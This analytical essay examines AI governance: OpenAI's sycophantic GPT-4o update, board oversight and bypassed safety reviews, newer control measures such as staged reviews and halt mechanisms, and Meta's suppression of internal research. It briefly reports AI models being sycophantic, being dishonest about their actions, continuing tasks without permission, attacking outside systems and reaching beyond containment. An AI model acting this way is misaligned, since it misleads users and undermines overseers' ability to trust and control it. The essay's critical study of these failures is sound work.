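OpenAI didn't run a test for sycophancy before launching the update, although people there knew it was something to look for. A researcher had described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and its staff were already working on a test but hadn't finished it by the launch. The remedy is to build the test and run it before every release.

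That remedy won't catch the next fault that nobody has learned to measure. The people who could act on the testers' concern heard it but judged the evidence too weak. To avoid a repeat, OpenAI needs a rule for what happens when experienced testers object but can't prove their case. Formal procedures for disagreement try to solve this kind of problem.

Each mistake made the other worse. With a sycophancy score, the testers would have had a measurement to weigh against the A/B results. If OpenAI had delayed the launch even a few days because of their doubts, someone could have built a crude test by giving the old and new versions 200 terrible business plans and counting how many each praised.

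### The case for trusting the metrics

OpenAI's decision was less foolish than it looks now. Suppose that six out of ten testers prefer the old version of a model. If testers had no real preference and chose at random, at least six would favour the old version about 38 percent of the time. In an A/B test with 10,000 comparisons, the new version would win 52 percent or more by chance only about once in 30,000 tries. A manager who trusts the larger sample over the smaller one is following standard statistical advice.

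Vague doubts are also easy to voice. Suppose that Larkfield's testers feel uneasy about 20 updates and are right about two of them. If every doubt delays a launch by two weeks, Larkfield loses 40 weeks to prevent two bad releases, and some of the delayed updates would have fixed real faults. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers' doubts prove justified, so outsiders can't tell whether two in 20 is too low or too high. Ordinary users' impressions are certainly unreliable. In September 2026, when some users complained that ChatGPT flattered them as much as ever, TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported five tests whose results contradicted them.

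It is also a little uncomfortable for a few designers to decide that hundreds of millions of people like the wrong thing. When OpenAI later released a less flattering model, some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend.

These are good reasons not to let every doubt block a launch, but they don't justify ignoring the doubts. A larger sample reduces random error but doesn't help with what the test didn't measure. With ten times as many users in its A/B test, OpenAI would only have become surer that people liked HH. Developers should use an expert's unease to decide what to measure next. If Larkfield spends two days on targeted testing for each of its 20 doubts, the testing takes 40 days instead of 40 weeks.

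### What OpenAI changed, and whether it lasted

In its May account, OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a launch. It promised to block launches on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B results look good. In principle, a tester's concern can now stop a release, but OpenAI didn't say who would weigh such a concern or how strong it would have to be.

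OpenAI seems to have kept its promise to measure sycophancy. It listed reduced sycophancy among the advances of GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. According to OpenAI's own figures, cited in PCWPlus' Hungarian report *Egy korszak véget ér*, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent in targeted tests. In early measurements of real use, it fell by 69 percent for free users and 75 percent for paying users. In October 2025, OpenAI added test sets for emotional reliance and mental health to its published safety results.

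*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an outside audit of chatbot interfaces, also found ChatGPT less sycophantic with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, but still counted nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. In separate tests through OpenAI's developer interface, the August version of GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as many negative behaviours as positive ones, and by October the ratio had reversed. A launch-day score may therefore be a poor guide to the behaviour users see two months later.

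The choice of metric also matters. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared a mildly and a strongly sycophantic chatbot persona. Both validated the user in about 94 percent of answers, as judged by GPT-4o, so a launch team that measured only validation would have thought them equally bad. But when each persona was given the same quarrel from each side's perspective, the strongly sycophantic one told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 63 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for the mild one.

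Commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one goal in the accompanying memo was to raise daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Daily use, which had counted in HH's favour, was therefore still a company target, though this doesn't show that OpenAI relaxed any test.

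The best evidence that a model's behaviour can now stop its launch came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was not always honest about what it had done and continued with tasks without asking for permission. The cancellation was a change from early 2025, when OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to track progress. But the company had other reasons to be careful. It had spent the summer dealing with the Hugging Face attack, and its announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

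GPT-6.1 Astra was also an easier case than HH, because OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns about it and it had done badly on the company's alignment tests, which measure how well a model keeps to what people want from it. In April 2025, testers had doubts about HH but its metrics were good. The promise to act on qualitative signals matters most in such cases.

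## What OpenAI's board was told about safety reviews, 2022 to 2026

The managers who launched the flattering version of GPT-4o had heard their testers' doubts, but former members of OpenAI's board say they were often told nothing about safety matters, or told things that were untrue. On 17 November 2023 the board fired Sam Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". He returned within a week, and three of the four directors who had voted to fire him left the board.

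OpenAI already had a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) with Microsoft, which had invested billions in the company. The board's job was to review new models, and changes to them, before they reached users. The outside directors depended largely on Altman to tell them what the DSB had reviewed and decided.

Much of the evidence comes from a trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, had sued the company for abandoning its charitable mission. The jury rejected the suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The case was about OpenAI's shift to a for-profit business, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled his directors. Almost everyone who testified about that has a stake in the answer. The former directors are defending their controversial decision to fire Altman, he is defending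 his reputation, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, now runs a rival AI company.

### The launch of ChatGPT

Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, said in a 2024 podcast interview that when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, "the board was not informed in advance. We learned about ChatGPT on ..." Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* prints the transcript and a reply from Bret Taylor, the new board's chair. Taylor said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues, but he didn't dispute her account of ChatGPT's release.

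Toner's account is probably true. She produced no document, but it is hard to prove that a message was never sent. OpenAI could refute her with a single email announcing the launch to the directors, and Taylor did not offer one.

By "the board", Toner must mean the directors who did not work at OpenAI. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, were directors as well as executives, and they would not have needed Twitter to learn about their own product. Only the outside directors could check on management independently, so the fact that other directors knew does little to lessen the problem.

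Altman could reasonably argue that the directors missed a product launch rather than a safety decision. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview and built it on a model that was not its most advanced. Few people there expected it to become one of the fastest-growing products in history, and boards don't normally approve every demonstration. But management had already decided that the launch was not a safety decision, so the directors could not judge that for themselves.

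### Three approvals and a test in India

Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal reported the next two episodes, which concern the DSB directly. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises that reporting.

In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that the DSB had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, which OpenAI was preparing to release. Toner later learned that the DSB had approved only one. OpenAI has not published the DSB's decisions, which would show how many it approved.

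If Hagey's account is right, this was worse than the silence about ChatGPT, because directors who had been told that the review board approved all three changes had no reason to ask about them. Toner made a similar complaint in her interview, without naming these changes. She said Altman gave the board inaccurate information "on multiple occasions" about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" for directors to know how well those processes worked.

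Hagey also reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the DSB's approval and that Altman had not told the board. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified about the test at the trial. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, the test was one of the red flags that led the directors to fire Altman. Campbell was rightly concerned about the precedent, because even if the test harmed nobody, it showed staff at both companies that a product team could go ahead without the DSB.

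By this account, Microsoft skipped the review, and Altman may not have known beforehand. The directors' complaint is that he did not tell them afterward that Microsoft had bypassed the main safety check on OpenAI's most powerful model.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyers

The most complete evidence concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that what Kwon was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing" (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath*, 2026).

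Sutskever described this episode in a 52-page memo that he sent to the independent directors before the firing. The memo opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and one section was titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, which reproduces parts of his sworn testimony of 1 October 2025, shows that he had little first-hand knowledge of the episode. All the screenshots in that section came from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had thought at the time that he knew Altman's position, but he testified, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it."

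Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review. Molo put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Schizer said a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. Schizer was answering a hypothetical question, so his opinion is not evidence that OpenAI skipped the review.

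Murati's testimony is better evidence because she heard both men herself, and it shows that they gave her different accounts. Only a written opinion from Kwon could rule out the possibility that he said something vague, such as that a modest update might not need a full review, and that Altman interpreted it the way he wanted.

### Lies or muddle?

When Molo listed four witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to or misled them (Sutskever, Murati, Toner and her fellow director Tasha McCauley), Altman said he did not agree with them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that he attributed the firing to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. Daily Journal reports that he also doubted whether candour was the board's full reason, since "they asked me to come back the next morning".

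The four witnesses on GPT-4 Turbo are close to a single source, because Sutskever got the story from Murati and the directors got it from the two of them. The claims about ChatGPT and the three approvals rest mainly on Toner's account.

Toner's argument is about the pattern, and Fortune (2026) covers her testimony to the jury about a "pattern of behavior". She conceded that Altman could always find an innocent-sounding explanation for any single case. If a director gives each of the four episodes a 60 percent chance of having an innocent explanation, and the episodes are independent, the chance that all four are innocent is 0.6⁴, or about 13 percent. But they may not be independent, because a hurried chief executive in a badly organised company would forget to mention a launch, confuse one approval with three and garble a lawyer's advice without meaning to deceive anyone. The chance could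 then be much higher than 13 percent.

Murati's own complaint fits either reading. She testified that she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reports that she still wanted him to stay.

Whether Altman lied or was confused matters much less for judging the review system than for judging his honesty. Either way, the directors had an incorrect count of approvals and no other regular source that would have corrected it.

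### The firing and the law firm's review

The directors eventually got other information, but late and outside the usual channels. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year before the firing. Toner said that Sutskever and Murati told the directors about their experiences mostly in October 2023, and that they had not felt comfortable doing so before. She also said that employees were afraid of retaliation. This is the silence that Morrison and Milliken described, but here it extended to Sutskever, who was both chief scientist and a director.

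Sutskever did not send his memo to Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions with the directors] disappear". He sent it by disappearing email because he feared a leak. Both precautions are understandable, but they meant that the directors were preparing to fire the head of the company based on a secret document, largely assembled from one executive's screenshots, which they could not easily show to anybody.

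The lack of better records hurt the directors as soon as they fired the chief executive. They were reluctant to explain the firing. Hagey reported that Murati and other executives gave them 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and said the executive team would quit otherwise. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees, including Murati and Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to leave. Sutskever later testified that the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced. Dismissing the chief executive is the strongest power a board has, but this board's decision lasted less than a week. Better records might not have saved the decision, since employees also had a lucrative share sale coming up, but the directors would have had something to show them.

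The new board commissioned a review by the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that the firm had found a breakdown in trust, that the old board had acted within its discretion, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Taylor later stressed the firm's conclusion that the firing was "not based on concerns regarding product safety or security", the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers.

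This does not clear Altman of misleading the board about safety. A board can stop trusting what its chief executive tells it about safety reviews without thinking that any particular product is dangerous. Fortune (2025) describes the stated concerns as about leadership and communication with the board, "particularly regarding AI safety", and both descriptions can be accurate. A finding that the conduct did not require removal also does not mean that Altman had been candid.

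Toner and McCauley pointed out that OpenAI did not give the WilmerHale report to employees, the press or the public. Law firms often keep such reports confidential, partly to protect witnesses who still work for the client. But without the report, outsiders know the conclusions of an inquiry into incomplete information only from the company's summary.

### Who reviews OpenAI's models now

In December 2023, a month after Altman's return, OpenAI published a plan that addressed the directors' main complaint. A new Safety Advisory Group would review all safety reports and send them "concurrently to Leadership and the Board of Directors" (quoted by ETV Bharat). Tong's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* also reported that executives would make decisions and the board could reverse them. Sending the reports to both at once is a simple and good idea. If the directors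 had received the DSB's decisions this way a year earlier, they could have seen that it had approved one enhancement, not the three they were told it had approved.

The group still exists. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes it as an internal group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. It recommends what safeguards a model needs, but OpenAI's leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations", so the group cannot stop a release itself.

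The framework largely sets the group's agenda by defining levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI has committed not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. But OpenAI's own evaluations determine whether a model has reached that level. If they underestimate the model's capabilities, the group may have no reason to ask for stronger safeguards.

The Safety and Security Committee, a board committee that OpenAI formed in May 2024, sits above the group. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) says that the committee oversees major model releases. Altman was one of its first members but left in September 2024, when OpenAI made the committee independent of management and announced that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were dealt with. OpenAI also said then that company leadership would brief the committee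 on the safety evaluations, which is more or less the arrangement that Toner complained about.

The committee's independence also depends on the board it belongs to. Altman testified that he had agreed to return in 2023 only if there was a new board that was "stable" and "would work with me". Molo asked whether Altman, who heads both OpenAI's for-profit company and the foundation that oversees it, could fire himself. Altman said that he had "no present intent of doing so". This doesn't show that the committee's members are timid, but they know that three of the four directors who removed Altman in 2023 left the board when he returned.

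In May 2026 OpenAI added a *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The new framework covers released models, but it covers models used internally only "in some cases", where they might get around oversight. The problems that summer came from models still being tested. In August, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems, OpenAI said it was rewriting its safety rules (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, 2026).

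In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI introduced two changes to how it reviews models. It added safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It also added staged reviews, one that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use and another before release.

| Body or procedure | What starts a review | Who supplies the evidence | Power |
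|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Capability levels in the Preparedness Framework | OpenAI's staff | Recommends, and leadership decides |
| Safety and Security Committee | A major model release | OpenAI's leadership | Can delay a release |
| Staged reviews | A move from research to staff use, or to release | A safety case | The model must pass before it moves |

A safety case requires someone to argue that a model is safe, and reviewers can object to gaps in the argument. Previously, reviewers had to find something wrong with the model themselves. But whoever writes the case also chooses the evidence, so if the team that wants to release the model writes it, reviewers will see the tests that the team thought worth mentioning.

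The staged reviews close part of a large gap, because OpenAI's employees may use a model for months before the public does. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face had not reached either stage, so a review before staff use would have come too late. One of the two models behind them was a research model that OpenAI was still testing. Before staff use, OpenAI relies on containment, monitoring, and the escalation protocol it announced after the attack. It can now also cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, but someone still has to know enough to give that order.

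### What a review board needs

A review board needs a trigger for its reviews that does not depend on other people's judgement. The Safety and Security Committee oversees "major" releases, so somebody has to decide which releases are major. ChatGPT might not have counted in November 2022, because it was a research preview built on an older model. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 might not have counted either, because it changed the personality of a model that OpenAI had released a year before. A better trigger is an event that nobody can redefine, such as a new version reaching its first thousand users outside the company. The board would then receive many trivial updates, but it could approve most of them in a minute. The staged reviews come closer to this, because it is easy to recognise when staff start using a model.

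The board also needs access to the results. Directors can't read every test log, and Schizer was right to tell the jury that a board oversees managers and does not do their work. But they can count approvals without any expertise, and Toner needed only the DSB's list of decisions to see that it contained one approval, not three. For harder questions, a committee needs its own staff, or at least the right to call in the evaluators without their managers present. Otherwise it could have the weaknesses of both NASA safety bodies, one of which visited too rarely while the other could not run its own tests.

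Every decision should be in writing, especially exemptions. A lawyer who thinks a model does not need a safety review should say so, with reasons, in a signed note to the review board. Murati instead heard the legal department's supposed opinion from Altman and had to ask Kwon whether it was real. She told Sutskever about the discrepancy, and he reported it to the directors without asking Kwon himself. In his deposition, Sutskever drew the sensible lesson from this that "secondhand knowledge is an invitation for further investigation". The court read the screenshots, which suggests that companies are no safer when they avoid written records for fear that a court may one day read them.

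A review board that sees only what people submit will have no record of the cases that matter most, those in which somebody bypassed it. The board can find them by comparing two lists that different people keep. Suppose that the servers at Larkfield, the invented firm, log every model version that reaches a user. In one quarter the log shows 12 versions, and the review board's minutes show decisions on ten. A clerk can find the other two in an hour, without anyone having to make an accusation.

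OpenAI could make this comparison for its own servers, but it would probably have missed the test in India, which Microsoft ran, unless it also included Microsoft's logs. A joint review board therefore needs deployment records from both companies, and the agreement that creates the board should require them. Until such comparisons are routine, a board will learn of a bypass only if an employee mentions it, and employees may be slow to raise concerns. OpenAI's chief scientist, though a director himself, waited about a year before telling the other directors what worried him.

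## Internal research that was stopped or restricted at Meta and OpenAI

OpenAI's directors lacked facts that others at the company had. A company can also keep everyone from learning the facts by stopping the research that would produce them. Former employees of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, say its lawyers stopped research on children because findings of harm would show that Meta had known about the harm.

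Most of this evidence concerns social media and virtual reality (VR), not AI. The evidence about Meta's AI chatbots is separate and points to a different failure.

### Lawyers and research on children

In September 2025 six current and former employees accused Meta of deleting or doctoring its safety research. Whistleblower Aid (2025), which represents them, said they had sent disclosures to Congress and two federal regulators. Two of the six, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee. Sattizahn worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024, mostly on user safety, and Savage led its research on young VR users until 2023. Both said Meta tightened its controls after another former employee, Frances Haugen, told Congress in 2021 what the company knew about its effects on teenagers.

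*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (Sattizahn, 2025) described Meta's controls on every stage of a study. Lawyers had to approve the plans, and Meta ruled out topics, questions and methods that might produce bad news. It could halt a study already under way. Outside contractors had to hold users' reports of harm so that Meta could claim not to know about them. Reviewers softened research reports or cut findings from them.

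In Sattizahn's first VR studies, 44 percent of users reported some harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to sexual advances. The harm caused anxiety or stress for 47 percent of the women and 23 percent of the men. Sattizahn says Meta then removed the questions about psychological harm from later research. In *Hidden Harms* (2026), the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, he recalls lawyers telling him dozens of times that such data was "too risky for us to have" because an outside audit would reveal that Meta knew about the harm.

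He also described an interview with a family in Germany. A boy said strangers in VR had asked his brother, who was about eight or nine, for nude photos. Meta tried to stop the questioning, but the mother wanted to hear more. Afterwards, Sattizahn said, Meta told the researchers to delete their notes and recordings.

In *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025), Savage said that Meta would not let her measure how many children were harmed in VR. She had also proposed Project Horton, a study of users' real ages. Meta's chief technology officer approved it with a budget of more than $1 million, but the company then cancelled it without explanation. Savage infers that only Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, could have overruled the technology officer, but she offered no record that Zuckerberg did so.

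Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company had done more than 180 studies, including some on harm to young people. His reply is in the transcript only because Sattizahn repeated it to dispute it, saying the number meant nothing if Meta had pruned the studies. The number is still evidence against the idea that Meta wanted to know nothing, and Sattizahn agreed that the company needed some research to create a paper trail.

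The two witnesses are credible on the main point. They testified under oath, gave the senators documents, and described the same methods. But Meta had fired Sattizahn, nobody from the company testified beside them, and some of the practices have innocent uses. For example, researchers at Meta have to delete raw data within 90 days to protect participants' privacy. This rule also means that if a lawyer cuts a slide from a report, nobody can reconstruct the finding after the data is deleted.

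Meta's internal restrictions, which were meant to keep information from hostile lawyers, also kept it from the company's own engineers. Sattizahn says Meta's law enforcement team investigated the use of the company's Ray-Ban glasses in the New Year's Day 2025 attack in New Orleans, but the restrictions prevented the team from telling the designers of future glasses what it had learned.

### Project Mercury

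Meta started Project Mercury in 2019 to study how its apps affected polarisation, news consumption, well-being and daily social life, according to Legal Reader's *Lawsuit* (2025). In 2020 its scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to see what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. These people reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves with others less.

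The study became public in November 2025 through court filings by American school districts suing Meta. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that Meta called off further work and declared internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. One employee insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another compared keeping quiet about the findings to the tobacco industry's conduct, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Accused of Concealing Research on Social Media’s Mental Health Impact*.

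Stone's public explanation, quoted by Fast Company, was that the study had failed to overcome "expectation effects". This is a serious objection because people who give up Facebook know they have done so, and there is no placebo version. If they have read for years that Facebook makes people miserable, they may report feeling better whatever it actually does to them.

But every study of this kind has that weakness, so Meta's scientists could have foreseen it before they ran theirs. To test for it, Nielsen could have asked people beforehand what they expected, then checked whether those who expected no change felt better too. Meta ended the work without resolving the doubt about its result.

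The school districts also allege that Meta lied to Congress about what it knew. Their filings are one side's selection from Meta's documents, and a week of self-reports can't establish that Facebook causes depression. But the filings show that Meta had a result it disliked, that some of its staff believed the result, and that the company chose not to find out whether it was correct.

### Why not knowing can pay

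Project Mercury became public through discovery, the process in which each side in an American lawsuit can demand the other's relevant internal documents. The documents gave the school districts' lawyers written evidence that people at Meta knew of a possible harm in 2020. Such evidence helps to prove that a company failed to warn its users or deceived them. It can also support punitive damages, which usually require proof that the company consciously disregarded a danger.

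Some legal duties depend on what a company knows. Under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a service aimed at the general public must get a parent's consent before collecting data from a user it actually knows is under 13. Savage told the senators that if Meta had better information about users' ages, it would have to close so many accounts that its usage figures would drop noticeably.

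At the hearing, Senator Ashley Moody described a Meta proposal for reducing the risk of sensitive research, and both witnesses confirmed it. Under the proposal, researchers could involve lawyers so that attorney-client privilege would protect their communications, or they could write more vaguely and avoid words like "illegal".

Attorney-client privilege lets a company keep its communications with its lawyers confidential when it is seeking legal advice. It does not cover the underlying facts, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), so copying a lawyer into an ordinary survey report shouldn't protect the report. Privilege also does not apply if a client uses the lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. In practice, though, it is hard to challenge a claim of privilege without having seen the document.

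Other legal rules penalize ignorance. A company can be liable in negligence for a danger it should have known about, so its failure to investigate becomes part of the case against it. The Supreme Court set two conditions for wilful blindness, which the ostrich instruction covers, in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011): the defendant must believe that a fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A lawyer's statement that data is too risky to have comes close to being evidence of both conditions.

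Whether these rules are strong enough depends on the sums involved. Suppose Larkfield sees a 50 percent chance that its product harms some users. If the harm is real and Larkfield never studied it, the company expects to lose $20 million in lawsuits, because plaintiffs will struggle to prove what it knew. If Larkfield finds the harm and does nothing, it expects to lose $100 million, but if it fixes the problem, it avoids the lawsuits.

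| Larkfield's choice | Expected cost if a fix costs $5 million | Expected cost if a fix costs $30 million |
|---|---|---|
| Don't study the harm | $10 million | $10 million |
| Study it and fix what turns up | $2.5 million | $15 million |
| Study it and do nothing | $50 million | $50 million |

Larkfield should do the research if the fix is cheap, but it saves money by skipping it if the fix is expensive. Research is legally dangerous mainly to a company that doesn't expect to act on it, which is why the VR testimony reflects so badly on Meta. Concern about publicity can also discourage research, since a developer that hasn't tested its systems may look better than one with bad results.

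If courts raised the cost of unstudied harm from $20 million to $60 million, skipping the research would cost Larkfield $30 million on average, and the research would be worth doing even with the expensive fix. "Should have known" rules are supposed to have this effect. Their weakness is that a plaintiff has to show what a proper study would have found, without having the study.

### The trials and settlements of 2026

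Meta lost a case in New Mexico in March 2026, and a day later a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). In August, the judge in the New Mexico case ordered Meta to pay $567 million, mostly for treatment services for young people (Associated Press, *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, 2026). A Kentucky school district settled with four companies in May for $27 million, of which Meta paid $9 million (Tech Policy Press).

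The largest case opened in Oakland on 18 August. Four states accused Meta of designing its platforms to be addictive to children and hiding the danger. Meta disputed this and pointed to its research, saying before the trial that it had "conducted in-depth research to understand the issues that matter most" (quoted in Education Week, 2026). Research can therefore also help a defendant, as evidence that it took care. A company that can choose which studies to run and keep gets this benefit with less risk that its research will be used against it.

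Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, told the jury that Meta had a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to children under 13 (Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies*). He also claimed that Meta had the technology to flag suspected under-13s, potentially millions of them, and make them verify their age (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Zuckerberg Did Not Make Child Safety a Priority at Meta*). His account supports what Savage said about VR, but comes from a different part of the company.

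Meta settled on 26 August, before Zuckerberg testified, so the jury never decided whether Meta had hidden what it knew. The deal covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Meta admitted no wrongdoing (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the deal after raising concerns about how Meta was handling attorney-client privilege.

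Over ten years, Meta will pay at least $12.2 billion, and up to $17.1 billion if rivals accept similar terms, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026). Meta's 2025 revenue was $201 billion, according to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026), so the minimum averages about 0.6 percent of that revenue per year. A company might rationally risk even this large a sum to keep its youngest users.

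*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, lists terms that include a ban on misleading statements about Meta's safety features and an independent auditor with wide access to information, who may take concerns directly to the states. None of the listed terms covers who may stop, edit or delete an internal study. The ban could make internal research less attractive to Meta, because a safety claim is easier to prove misleading when the company's own study contradicts it.

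### Meta's rules for its AI chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", Meta's guide of more than 200 pages for staff and contractors on what its chatbots could say. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* quotes a rule that it was "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The rules did not allow chatbots to describe sexual actions to a child during roleplay.

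Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document, according to Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. The Decoder quotes Stone as saying that such content was "inconsistent with our policies" and reports that Meta later changed its chatbots to block romantic conversations with teenagers.

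Meta's policy staff had approved the rule, so it is hard to see how it could be inconsistent with the company's policies. The approvers may have read the rule and thought it acceptable, or they may have signed a very long document without reading all of it. Either way, the people whose job was to object had the information and did not object.

This case concerns Meta's VR research and doesn't show that the company stopped research on its chatbots. Sattizahn told the senators that he had never worked on the chatbots, and both witnesses had left before most of Meta's push into generative AI. It is reasonable to infer that Meta treats chatbot research as it reportedly treated VR research, but so far this is only an inference.

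### OpenAI's economists

In late 2025, four anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic damage AI might cause, and that this had contributed to at least two people leaving. One of them was the economist Tom Cunningham. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm".

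Soon afterwards Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, sent a memo saying that the company should "build solutions" and not just publish research on hard subjects, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. Kwon wrote that OpenAI should still talk about these subjects, but that people expect the company that puts AI into the world to take responsibility for the outcomes.

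OpenAI rejected the accusation, saying the team does "rigorous analysis" of how AI is shaping the economy, including where it causes disruption (Briefly, *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*).

Kwon's position is defensible as a guide to how a company should spend its money, but it is a poor rule for deciding what to publish, because policymakers may need to know about a problem years before anyone has a solution. OpenAI also has an interest in not publishing gloomy forecasts about jobs, since they could bring regulation.

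OpenAI had shown some signs of sensitivity about publishing before. Fortune (2024) notes that Altman had criticised Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. The evidence that OpenAI restricted research is much weaker than the evidence in Meta's case. It rests largely on anonymous sources and a farewell note, and nobody quoted identifies a finding that OpenAI blocked or alleges that it deleted data. If the departing staff are right, OpenAI was protecting its political position. Legal liability is an unlikely motive, because it would be difficult to sue an AI company for predicting unemployment.

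### Suppression or quality control?

Companies often reject research for good reasons, such as small samples, leading questions, or conclusions that go beyond the data. A manager's email rejecting a flawed study may read the same as one suppressing a sound study, so the email alone may not show why the research was stopped.

A reviewer's actions after objecting are more informative. A reviewer who cares about quality will usually want a better study, and will let the researchers keep their data and record their disagreement. By that standard, the reported removal of Sattizahn's questions about psychological harm looks like suppression, because the stated worry was that the answers would show what Meta knew. Project Mercury is less clear. Meta had a real methodological complaint, but it ended the work when it could have improved it. OpenAI's case can't be settled without the drafts and the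 reviewers' comments.

It also matters whether reviewers block favourable studies as readily as unfavourable ones. Suppose Larkfield's researchers finish 20 studies, ten favourable to the company and ten unfavourable, and reviewers block seven. If the results had no influence and the studies were equally sound, there would be only about a 3 percent chance that six or more of the blocked studies were unfavourable. An auditor who found that pattern should read the blocked studies to check whether the unfavourable ones were less sound. Larkfield could avoid most of the suspicion by having reviewers approve each study's method before anyone sees its results.

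The auditor would need a list of every proposed study, including those that never started, showing who stopped each cancelled study and why. After the 2025 hearing, senators asked Meta for its internal research on child safety and its procedures for reviewing research proposals, according to *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta* (2025), from Senator Blackburn's office. Only a record of the cancellation would show who ended Project Horton and why, since the review procedures may look sensible and the project had more than $1 million and the chief technology officer's approval.

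## What OpenAI disclosed about its agent incidents in 2026, and to whom

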